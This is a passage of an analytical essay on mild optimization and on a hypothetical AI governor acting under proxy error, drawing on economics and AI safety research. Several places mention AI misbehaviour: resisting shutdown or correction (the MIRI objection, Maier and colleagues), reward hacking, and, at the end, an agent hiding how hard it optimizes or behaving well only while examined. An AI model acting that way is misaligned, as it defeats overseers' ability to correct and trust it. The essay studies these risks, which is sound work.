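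The early experiments are mildly encouraging. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports making AI agents risk-averse by training them on a written description of the desired character, with no labelled examples. The method did as well as the alternatives or better, though risk-aversion training also changed other behaviour relevant to safety. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues taught a small language model to avoid risk when the stakes were low, then tested it with astronomically high ones. According to Forethought, much but not all of the caution carried over.

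One clear advantage of concave utility over satisficing and quantilizing is that the agent's caution is less likely to disappear when it hands over power. As a reply on Forethought's newsletter points out, an agent with diminishing returns still maximizes expected utility. It therefore rates a successor with the same utility function highest. But the successor will also inherit any error in the proxy.

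### Using less of an uncertain instrument

Economists have a much older argument for holding back. The economist William Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered policymakers who don't know exactly how strongly their instruments work. In the simplest case there is one instrument and one target. Let T be the change the policymaker wants, x the amount by which she moves the instrument, and b the effect of each unit. She knows that b has mean b̄ and standard deviation σ. An unrelated shock ε, with mean zero, also affects the outcome. She wants the smallest expected squared miss, which is

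E[(bx + ε − T)²] = (b̄x − T)² + σ²x² + Var(ε).

The first term is the square of her average miss. The second grows with x because a larger dose of an uncertain medicine has a more uncertain effect. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

x = (T/b̄) · 1/(1 + σ²/b̄²).

A policymaker who was sure of the effect would choose T/b̄. One who is unsure should do only a fraction of that.

Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by 4 points, and each one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the bank ignored the uncertainty, it would raise the rate by 8 points. The formula gives 80 percent of that, or 6.4 points. Inflation then falls by only 3.2 points on average, but the expected squared miss, excluding the shock, drops from 4 to 3.2. If the standard deviation were as large as the average effect, the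 bank should raise the rate by half as much as it would under certainty.

A policymaker who is unsure only about outside disturbances can act as if they were certain to equal their average, because their variance doesn't affect the best policy. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* traces this principle, called certainty equivalence, to papers from the 1950s by Theil and by Simon.

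Alan Blinder, an economist who helped run the US central bank, turned Brainard's result into a rule of thumb. As *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) reports it, the bank should work out the right policy while ignoring uncertainty, "and then do less". Blinder thought this extremely wise but admitted that the result isn't robust.

### When uncertainty calls for stronger action

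Later economists found exceptions to attenuation, as Reinhart notes in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World* (2003). The Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) describes three, including two from 2002. Söderström showed that a central bank should act more aggressively if it doesn't know how long inflation will persist, because the uncertainty comes from the inflation that remains, and removing more of it makes the future more predictable. Giannoni ranked strategies by their worst outcomes for inflation and unemployment and found that aggressive action had the least bad one, so fear of the worst case can be a reason to do more.

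In the third case, from Dupraz and colleagues (2023), people know that the bank will hold back. In the example above, a bank that offsets 80 percent of a 4-point shock leaves inflation 0.8 points too high. Suppose firms expect this and raise their prices by a further 0.8 points. The bank offsets 80 percent of that as well, leaving another 0.16, which firms also come to expect, and so on. The total pressure on prices reaches 5 points, of which the bank offsets 4, leaving inflation one point above target. To do this, the bank raises the rate by 8 points, as much as a bolder bank would have. According to the Banque de France post, if people take time to recognize the shock, the bank can start cautiously but must eventually respond in full.

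Citizens would learn a cautious governor's habits too. If factory owners know that it always stops at four fifths of the pollution cut it considers right, some will put off buying cleaner equipment.

### Doubt about effects and doubt about values

Brainard's result assumes a policymaker who knows her goals but is uncertain about the effects of her policies, so only part of it applies to a governor whose values may be wrong.

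Suppose the governor thinks the right inflation rate is equally likely to be 2 percent or 4 percent. It minimizes the expected squared miss by aiming for 3 percent and pursuing that target as hard as if it knew 3 percent was right. This kind of doubt changes the governor's target without giving it a reason to optimize less hard.

Now suppose that raising interest rates does a harm that the proxy omits, such as bankrupting family businesses, and that the harm grows with the square of the increase. If its expected size is cx², it adds to the total in the same way as σ²x², and the best increase becomes

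x = b̄T/(b̄² + σ² + c).

With c = 0.25, the governor should raise the rate by about 3.6 points instead of 6.4. So Brainard's argument does apply to values when hidden harm grows with the amount of intervention. The satisficing governor had a good reason to settle for less only under a similar condition, that hidden harm is more likely near the top of the ranking.

But somebody has to supply c. A central bank can estimate σ from past changes in interest rates, but no record shows the size of a harm that nobody measures. The governor also needs an instrument that it can use by degrees, such as a tax that it can raise by 80 percent of the planned amount. It can't partly outlaw a political party in the same way. Doing less is safer only if the hidden harm comes from acting, and if a pension fund will run out in twenty years, the hidden harm comes from leaving it alone.

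### A governor with several candidate objectives

The designers could give the governor several candidate objectives, each with a probability of being the true one, instead of adjusting a single objective. LessWrong's *Moral uncertainty* describes such an AI as having a utility function whose values depend on which possible world it is in. The article adds that this functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it.

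Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing under this kind of doubt. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Moral uncertainty* describes following the most probable theory, maximizing expected value across theories, and simulating a parliament in which theories have influence proportional to their probability and can trade with each other. A more cautious governor could choose the programme with the best worst case. The invented programmes below show how much the choice of rule matters.

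| Programme | If income matters most (50%) | If equality does (30%) | If liberty does (20%) | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth | 100 | 10 | 10 | 55 | 10 |
| Growth with redistribution | 85 | 80 | 30 | 72.5 | 30 |
| Slow reform | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A governor that follows the most probable objective chooses rapid growth. One that maximizes expected value chooses growth with redistribution, and one that judges policies by their worst case chooses slow reform. The second and third governors are more moderate because they account for doubt about the objective, and they need neither random choice nor a threshold.

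Explicit doubt about values also gives the governor a reason to investigate. Suppose a survey would reveal which objective is right but reduce the final score by 5 points. The governor could then choose the best programme for that objective, for an average score of 86, or 81 after the reduction, compared with the 72.5 it can expect by acting now. A quantilizer has no built-in reason to find out what people want, because it treats its proxy as fixed.

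Expected value is vulnerable because it requires a common scale. If the designers had measured liberty in units a tenth the size, every number in the liberty column would be ten times larger, and slow reform would have the highest expected value. An improbable objective with enormous stakes can also outweigh all the others. The worst-case rule has a different weakness, since anyone who can add an objective that gives the options low enough scores can control the choice.

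### Whether a good enough scientist needs no mildness

The strongest argument against mild optimization is that it corrects a mistake a competent AI wouldn't make. A governor that knows its values may be wrong, and reasons properly about that, should avoid extreme policies that are bad bets. Dearnaley's *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* develops a version of this argument for value learners, which are AIs that try to discover what people prefer and act on their best current understanding.

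He starts from what an AI needs for scientific research. It has to compare rival hypotheses, allow for the optimizer's curse, and know where its models stop working, because nearly every scientific model is reliable only within some range. A good researcher can take sensible bets when she knows the odds, but when she isn't sure her model is right, she should assume that acting on a mistake will probably make things worse.

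A value learner applies these habits to its model of human preferences. Before it acts, it must be able to predict both what will happen and whether people will like the result. If a policy would make either prediction unreliable, and the outcome could be very bad, the AI will generally do more research instead of adopting the policy. Dearnaley suggests that progress might then depend on how fast AIs can survey people about what they want. He expects some questions, such as what costs are acceptable for a cancer cure, to be much easier than others, such as how AIs could acceptably take over the functions of government.

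His pessimism is milder than assuming the worst. Mistaken actions, like random ones, tend to create disorder, which is terrible for a working city but might improve a minefield. So a governor should be more afraid of mistakes in a country that already works fairly well than in one that a tyrant has arranged to his own liking.

Dearnaley argues that an AI without these abilities would be bad at science and therefore less dangerous. On this view, mild optimization becomes less necessary as value learners become more capable.

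The argument is correct if the true objective is on the governor's list and the probabilities are sound. In that case, no mild method can have a higher expected value than maximizing across the list. A lottery's expected value is an average of the expected values of the programmes in it, so it can't exceed that of the best one. The calculation would already account for the extremal errors that justify mildness for a simple maximizer.

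The assumptions are demanding, though. Dearnaley excludes AIs with a fixed utility function written by people, for which he confidently predicts doom, so the argument doesn't apply to a governor with a fixed proxy. He also says he knows of no way to build the required reasoning into a neural network with current training methods alone, and that it may not be possible. He concedes that the AI may not have considered the right hypothesis.

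### An objective missing from the list

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an example of such an omission. Its AI wants to cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is uncertain only about the colour. It represents this doubt correctly and may even ask people which colour they prefer, but no answer to that question will make it reconsider the paperclips.

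The governor in the table could have the same problem. Suppose none of its three objectives counts loneliness, and rapid growth causes enough loneliness to lower its true value by 90. The governor carries out ten surveys, and each result is twice as likely if income matters most as it is under either of the other objectives. The probability of the income objective rises from 50 percent to 99.9 percent. This removes the governor's caution but doesn't correct the omission of loneliness, so it switches from growth with redistribution to rapid growth, which has a true value of 10.

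The article presents this as a dispute between MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. MIRI objects that an AI defers to people only while it expects to learn from them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, and if its list was wrong, it will confidently pursue the wrong objective. It may even resist being switched off before it finishes learning, because it can foresee how much good, by its own standards, it will do afterward.

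Dearnaley could reply that a good scientist notices when none of her hypotheses fits. If lonely people complain after the governor predicted that they would be content, it should suspect that its list of hypotheses is incomplete. This is probably right for harms that people recognize and report, but it is less convincing for harms to foreigners and future generations, who don't answer the surveys, or for changes that the schools have taught people to welcome. The governor could also treat the complaints as mistakes, since any theory of human preferences has to allow that people sometimes misjudge what they want.

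### Measuring doubt by disagreement

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tests a way to make this kind of caution automatic. Several neural networks estimate the value of each action, and several annotators rate it. When the networks' estimates or the annotators' ratings differ, the agent gives the reward less weight, so it has less reason to pursue high scores where evidence is limited or people's judgments conflict.

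Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer incidents of reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designer didn't want) than with standard methods. The largest reduction was in simple grid worlds, and the annotators were simulated. Safety violations stayed near zero when she added 10 to 30 percent noise to the ratings, while the other methods got steadily worse.

The method explicitly assumes that the proxy's likely error rises with measured disagreement. In a simplified version, a governor subtracts one standard deviation of disagreement from each score. A sweeping reform that scores 100 with a disagreement of 40 falls to 60, behind a familiar policy that scores 80 with a disagreement of 5. But like any discount for uncertainty, this one covers only doubts that somebody has. If every network learned from the same statistics, and every annotator forgot about loneliness, they may all agree on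 the reform. With a disagreement of 5, the reform would keep a score of 95 and win.

### Doubt without probabilities

A governor could admit that its list may be incomplete without guessing what is missing. In the thousand-programme example, maximizing did best when the harm was equally likely to be anywhere, while a random draw from the better programmes had the best worst case. If a governor has no basis for such probabilities and so maximizes its worst-case expected value, it will therefore choose by lottery even without an instruction to do so.

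Carey notes in *When to use quantilization* that, under Taylor's assumptions about hidden costs, a quantilizer's lottery is the best of this kind. Dearnaley is right in the sense that a governor which represents this doubt correctly will become cautious without a separate rule, but its caution is a form of mild optimization.

The disagreement is then about which kind of doubt a governor should have. A worst-case rule treats hidden costs as if an enemy had placed them. That can be reasonable even though nobody intends harms such as loneliness, because lobbyists look for programmes whose harms the proxy misses, and a powerful search finds such programmes without anyone intending it. Where the governor has good evidence about where harm lies, it should use probabilities, because a worst-case rule would ignore that evidence. It might have such evidence for road safety, which has a century of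 accident records, but probably not for laws on schooling or speech.

Designers could also compromise by guarding only against hidden costs that a learning system could recognize from examples. They could train one network to look for such costs and another to choose programmes that avoid them. This would be easier to build and less wasteful than protection against every conceivable cost. But it wouldn't protect against harms that the first network couldn't learn to recognize, and the designers would still have to choose the base distribution and estimate its average hidden harm.

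## What caution costs and when it pays

A mild governor gives up some benefit on each choice, whether or not the policy it passed over would have done any harm. In return it runs a smaller risk of disaster. Let B be the benefit it forgoes, L the loss if disaster strikes, and p the probability of disaster under each way of choosing. Mildness pays when

(p_max − p_mild) × L > B.

This is the earlier comparison of hidden costs with proxy scores, with each hidden cost written as a probability times a loss. If the governor gives up 5 points by being cautious, and a disaster would lose 1,000 points, caution is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of disaster by more than half a percentage point.

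| Benefit forgone | Loss in a disaster | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 5 percentage points |
| 5 | 100 | 5 percentage points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.5 of a point |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.05 of a point |

A disaster from which a country never recovers belongs in the last row. If good government is worth 100 points a year, a century without it is a loss of 10,000 points. But caution can't reduce the risk by more than the maximizer's own chance of disaster. If that chance is only 0.3 percent and a disaster would lose 1,000 points, removing all of the risk saves 3 points on average, which isn't worth giving up 5.

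### Who could supply the numbers

The governor has scored both policies, so it can estimate B, but the optimizer's curse probably makes its estimate too high. If 3 of the 5 points come from lowering the median income until fewer families count as poor, the real sacrifice is 2 points.

The governor is a much worse source for L. If its proxy gives loneliness no weight, it will value the loss from a lonely society at zero. Historians and insurers can put rough figures on wars and famines. To value losses of liberty or companionship, somebody has to ask the people who would suffer them.

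The probabilities are the hardest part, because "disaster" mixes a forecast with a value judgement. It would help to separate the two. For example, the governor could forecast that 40 percent of adults will speak to nobody on most days under a certain housing programme, and citizens could say whether they would call that a disaster. Citizens would have to choose which questions to ask, because a governor with the wrong values won't know which forecasts would alarm them. But they can't ask about harms they haven't thought of.

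The historical record is the only guide to harms that no one predicts. Researchers could look at laws passed fifty years ago and count how many did serious, unforeseen damage. That would give a rough value for p_mild if the mild governor chooses among similar laws. It would be almost no help in estimating p_max, because the top of a superintelligent governor's ranking may contain programmes unlike any in the record. It is therefore easier for the designers to use the inequality to work out how large a fall in risk would justify the sacrifice, then judge whether a fall that large is believable.

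### Fifty thousand lives

Suppose the best health programme a governor can find would save 1,000,000 lives, the milder choice would save 950,000, and the disaster to avoid would kill 10 million people. B is now 50,000 deaths, and the break-even fall in risk is again half a percentage point.

One view is that no government may accept this. The proxy measures deaths correctly, so the 50,000 deaths are about as certain as anything in politics, while the disaster is conjecture. A hospital that withheld a working treatment because of an unspecified worry would face prosecution.

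The other view is that the 50,000 lives lost are like an insurance premium. A household that pays for fire insurance for forty years and never has a fire hasn't wasted its money. If mildness lowers the chance of losing 10 million people by one percentage point, it saves 100,000 lives on average, twice as many as it loses.

The comparison with insurance is weaker than it looks, because the householder who pays the premium also collects after a fire, while the people who die because the better programme wasn't chosen get nothing back. Insurers also set premiums from records of past claims, and here there are hardly any. Still, the first view can't be right in general, because it would forbid any precaution that is certain to cause deaths, even one meant to prevent a larger loss that is likely but not certain.

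It matters a good deal how the last 50,000 lives are saved. Perhaps faster ambulances and a better supply of drugs save 45,000 of them, and compulsory implants that report everyone's heartbeat to the governor save the other 5,000. Refusing only the implants means saving 5,000 fewer people, so the fall in risk needed to justify it is a tenth as large as for refusing the whole programme. Choosing the parts of a programme separately brings back the danger of harmful combinations, but ambulances and drug supplies seem unlikely to be part of one.

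### When second best is still far better than human government

The loss can seem minor if the governor is good enough. If a human government would have saved only 100,000 people, the mild governor still achieves 94 percent of the maximizer's improvement over that government.

But the inequality does not include what a human government would have done, and the 50,000 deaths still count even though 850,000 other people fared better than they once would have. The comparison with a human government does affect L, because a country that already gets most of the benefit has more to lose in a collapse. A higher L makes mildness slightly easier to justify.

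The figure of 950,000 depends on the mild method being able to choose programmes far better than human ones. A quantilizer whose base consists of past human programmes can't do this, and its choice might save 150,000 lives. The sacrifice would then be 850,000 lives, and the risk would have to fall by 8.5 percentage points to make up for it. Designers can reduce the sacrifice by admitting superhuman programmes to the base, but they know least about the safety of those programmes.

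### When an incomplete objective ends in ruin

Whether a fall of half a point or of 8.5 points is believable depends on what is at the top of the ranking. In the resource model that Neth discusses, a maximizer drives every good that the proxy omits to its lowest possible level. This need not be a disaster, since a proxy that omits public statues would only leave the country without statues.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when the outcome in this model can be arbitrarily bad. The first requirement is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set.) This holds, for instance, when each extra unit of a good brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses. The second is that at least one omitted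 good can fall very low. Given the first condition, for any level of utility, however low, a maximizer will eventually take people below it if some omitted good has a low enough floor.

One example is a website that should promote advertising revenue, worthwhile engagement, variety and the well-being of its community, but whose proxy includes only two of these four goals. Whichever two the proxy includes, true utility ends below where it started, although it rises at first when they are revenue and engagement.

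That early rise is the opportunity for a mild governor, but we can't tell from the theorem how long it lasts, because the theorem covers optimization carried to completion. The theorem also assumes that goods always compete. In a real economy, some omitted goods help produce the ones the proxy includes, so a governor that maximizes income will keep schools open even if its proxy ignores education. That protection lasts only while the governor needs educated workers, which may not be long once machines do most of the work. Only some goods, such as clean water but not statues, have the low floor, so the theorem is most worrying when designers can't rule out having omitted something like water.

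A small error in a proxy's weights can keep an agent from reaching the intended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a large reward only by passing through a stepping stone. If the proxy gives even slight credit for being at the stepping stone, the agent may stay there, because going on to the goal means a long wait before the next reward. Similarly, a governor whose proxy gives slight credit for budget surpluses might keep saving for a hospital and never build it.

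*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a broader conclusion about agents that pursue a fixed objective and judge only outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, an extremely capable agent of this kind avoids catastrophe only if its designers convey an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting its capability by the right amount also avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. In the paper's comparison, a robot that acts without knowing anything about the world or its task falls over and does no harm, while a superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal rearranges the world, probably catastrophically.

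This is about the most direct support in the literature for stopping short of full optimization, but one of its conditions fits a governor badly. Marklund and colleagues assume that simple or random behaviour is safe, which is plausible for their example of a coding agent at an electricity company, because nobody would accept its random changes. But a governor's random decree has the force of law, and officials may carry it out. Making a governor less capable would also spoil its forecasts, so it seems better to keep the forecasts and limit its choice of actions.

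### How the errors are distributed

Other results concern the size of the largest errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as true value plus an error and examines how true value changes as an agent accepts only higher and higher scores. A quantilizer selects in the same way as q shrinks, so the paper's result applies to it.

If a proxy's error is independent of true value and very large errors are extremely rare, as with a bell curve, harder selection keeps raising true value. A governor with such a proxy should optimize as hard as it can. But if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning huge errors are less rare, and true value has a much thinner tail, the average true value of the selected options falls back to the average of the base as selection gets harder, because the highest scores then reflect only luck.

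In that second result, the maximizer does badly but not ruinously, ending up no better than a governor that picked at random from the base. This supports mildness without relying on the insurance argument, because the 5 points that the mild governor forgoes exist only in the score, but it doesn't support the idea that there is a disaster at the top of the ranking.

For harder selection to reduce true value, the errors have to be largest where the programmes are worst. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives a case in which the error averages zero at every level of true value, but its tail is thickest for the worst options. Selecting harder then drives true value down without limit. Something similar could happen in government, because people who are frightened enough of their government say in surveys that they are content. Surveys may therefore overstate the value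 of the most repressive programmes the most.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that true value and error are independent. If both follow bell curves, true value still rises under harder selection as long as it varies more than the error does. In their other case, low true value goes with large errors, and harder selection drives true value down to its minimum. True value falls faster as the required score rises if the error has a thinner tail. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², doubling the required score eventually cuts true value to a quarter, and if it falls as 1/x⁴, to a sixteenth. But a quantilizer selects from a top fraction q rather than by a required score, and for both tails their formulas imply that halving q halves true value in the limit of small q.

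The thickness of the error distribution's tail, which gets most of the attention, matters less than which programmes carry the errors. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote. Suppose measurement is exact for very good and very bad options and noisy only for middling ones. Even though the noise follows a bell curve and averages zero, the top scores all go to middling options. Similarly, a government that measures its established programmes well and its fashionable ones badly would keep choosing the fashionable ones.

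The available evidence comes from chatbots. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score chatbot answers and found no clear sign of heavy tails. But other researchers have seen quality fall when a chatbot optimizes such scores too hard, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in the scores depend on the quality of the answers. Nobody has measured either property for public policy.

*On Goodhart's law* also gives a rule of thumb for how selective to be. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, an agent should choose from at least roughly the top half of the options, and at 0.99, from at least the top 14 percent. Safely narrowing the choice to the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be too cautious, though. In another of the paper's cases, where the goal also has a fairly thick tail, it would stop at about 1 option in 256, but harm begins only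 at about 1 in 4 million.

The paper's simulation is closer to a governor's situation. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever he has already seen, and the proxy underestimates the drift. Proxy scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, but the setting with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. A governor that shapes its citizens' tastes and underestimates how much it does so could make the same mistake.

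### Deriving the degree of mildness from the error

If the right amount of optimization depends on the proxy's error, the designers could measure the error and calculate the amount. Gillen, in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes to do this in four steps:

1. Learn a model of what people value from examples that they have rated. The model gives a range of possible values for each option, not a single score.
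2. Test the model on rated examples that it didn't learn from, and calculate an upper limit on its average error over ordinary options.
3. Consider every true objective that is compatible with that limit.
4. Choose the probabilities for the options that do best under the worst of those objectives.

The result is often exactly a quantilizer. Sometimes it also excludes the top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy to trust. As the model of values improves, the limit on its error falls and the agent optimizes harder, without anyone having to choose q by intuition.

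The drawback is that such limits tend to be loose. Gillen cites an upper limit of about 16 percent on the error of a program that recognizes handwritten digits, when the actual error is about 1.8 percent. If designers overestimated the average hidden cost by the same factor in the example of the thousand programmes, they would set q at about 0.42 instead of 0.14, and the true guarantee would be about 76 instead of 86. That loss is tolerable, and overestimating is much better than underestimating by the same factor.

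A more serious difficulty, which Gillen acknowledges, is that the test examples have to resemble the options the governor will consider, and people have to be able to rate them. The limit gives no protection against an option with no counterpart in the data. Gillen also expects the method to restrict an agent's abilities severely until people get much better at teaching it their values, which would tempt the agent's owners to bypass the method.

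A commenter on the post adds that almost any way of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst case, so a society can't use the mathematics to decide which worst case to guard against. There is also little practical experience with quantilization. Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization* outlines a project to test it in games with faulty rewards or on small language models, but the project still has to find a workable approximation.

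### A limit before an unknown breaking point

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) think the error in training general-purpose AI can't be measured well enough for a calculation like Gillen's. A trained system never fully satisfies its objective, because its network is finite, its data are incomplete and its training stops early. The objective also only approximates what the developers want. Nobody can write down the true goal, so there is no way to find out how the errors are distributed or when further optimization starts to do harm. Past that point, a capable system may resist correction, and the damage may be permanent. They conclude that developers need a limit fixed on principle, for instance by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin.

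The premises that training and objectives are imperfect are hard to dispute. The claim that harmful over-optimization is a plausible default is less certain, because it relies on proofs for particular distributions, and those proofs show that the outcome can be anything from steady improvement to ruin.

Knowing that the proxy will break somewhere is also not enough to set a limit, because nobody can leave a margin before a point that might be anywhere. Suppose each step of optimization gains 1 point until the proxy breaks, and a break loses 1,000 points and ends all further gains. If the break is equally likely to come at any of the first 2,000 steps, the governor should stop after 1,000, since the chance that the next step will break the proxy is then 1 in 1,000. If the break is equally likely to come at any of the first 500, the governor shouldn't take even one step. Maier and colleagues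 are right that ignorance is a reason for caution when the loss is so much larger than the gain, but setting the limit requires both the stakes and a rough guess about where the break lies.

Their limit also applies to training, so it would spoil a governor's forecasts too. Limiting how the governor chooses seems better, provided people can verify that the governor obeys the limit.

### Harm that mildness leaves in place

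Some errors do as much damage under a mild governor as under a maximizer. Suppose the proxy counts only citizens and leaves out two million migrant workers, and every programme near the top of the ranking houses them badly, doing a hidden harm of 60. The best programme is then worth 40 and a mild choice 35, so the country loses 5 by being mild and prevents none of the harm. A base drawn from past legislation wouldn't help, because the workers had no vote in those parliaments. The objective needs to count them, or they need rights that no programme can override.

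Mildness can also raise the risk of disaster, when the disaster comes from doing too little. Suppose that after the fungus destroys the world's cereal crops, familiar rationing schemes leave a 20 percent chance of mass starvation, while making sugar in paper mills leaves a 2 percent chance of starvation and adds a 3 percent chance of some unforeseen catastrophe. The bolder sugar programme then carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, compared with 20 percent for rationing. Designers who counted only the disasters that a governor causes by acting would wrongly conclude that rationing was safer.

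Letting the governor lift its own limits by declaring an emergency would be dangerous, because it would score higher on its proxy each time it declared one. An emergency exception would be safer if people declared the emergency, limited the exception to one field, such as food supply, and set an end date.

### Rivals

A governor may not be free to optimize mildly if others don't. Suppose two countries start out equal, but one has a mild governor and grows 3 percent a year, while its neighbour has a maximizer and grows 3.5 percent. After fifty years the neighbour's economy is 27 percent larger, and it can afford a larger army. The benefit forgone, B, now includes some of the mild country's security, so it grows every year. Each government might loosen the limits on its own governor for fear of the other, even if it would prefer that both stay mild.

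A governor of the whole world, or of a country that nobody threatens, escapes this pressure. It can forgo half a point of growth indefinitely and lose nothing more. Having no rivals also raises L, which makes mildness more valuable. When one country in a hundred ruins itself, the others can send food, take in refugees and learn from the mistake, but a world under a single governor has no neighbours to do so.

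Pressure can still come from inside. An opposition party could promise to let the governor optimize a little harder and point to the hospitals this would pay for. A reader of Gillen's post raises the same worry about AI developers, that each small step looks harmless and people notice only afterwards that they have gone too far. Gillen hopes that a q calculated from evidence will be harder to tamper with than one somebody picked. Central banks get similar protection from following a published rule, though governments sometimes change the rule.

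### Loosening the limit as evidence arrives

The designers could adjust the governor's mildness over time, starting it close to imitation and letting it select more strictly as they learn about hidden harm.

Suppose people draw n programmes at random from the base and examine each after it has run long enough to show its effects. If all n are harmless, people can be 95 percent confident that at most about 3/n of the base is harmful. With a harm of 1,000 and scores from 0 to 100, the earlier formula for the best q then gives the following.

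| Harmless programmes examined | Upper limit on average hidden cost | Best q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 1 (imitation) | 0 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.45 | 55 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.14 | 86 |
| 30,000 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 96 |

Most of the benefit arrives by the third row, but that row requires 3,000 thorough examinations, and no government has assessed its programmes on that scale. Trials of single measures in separate districts would increase the number of examinations faster, but they would miss harms that appear only when a whole country adopts the measure.

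Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as well. In their model, people revise it at regular intervals so that it contains the goods they currently care about most, relative to the resources those goods require. If hospitals are short of beds, people add hospitals to the proxy, and if building them uses up parkland, people add parks. Each round is guaranteed to improve matters if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If the agent might waste resources, the only safe course in the worst case is to switch it off at once. People must also remain able to revise the proxy, so the governor can't have any say over the revisions.

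How soon the limit can be loosened depends on how long harms take to appear. A vaccine programme shows most of its effects within a few years, but a school curriculum may take thirty to show its effects on students. If the milder curriculum forgoes 5 points a year, waiting thirty years loses 150 points. It therefore makes sense to loosen the limit field by field, early for road safety and late for schooling, and to tighten it again when an examination finds harm.

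The evidence is weaker if the governor knows that good behaviour will lead to more freedom. Gillen mentions that a trained agent might pretend to optimize less strongly than it does. A governor that wanted looser limits could choose harmless programmes while people were counting them, so the examination has to cover how it makes its choices as well as what it has chosen so far.
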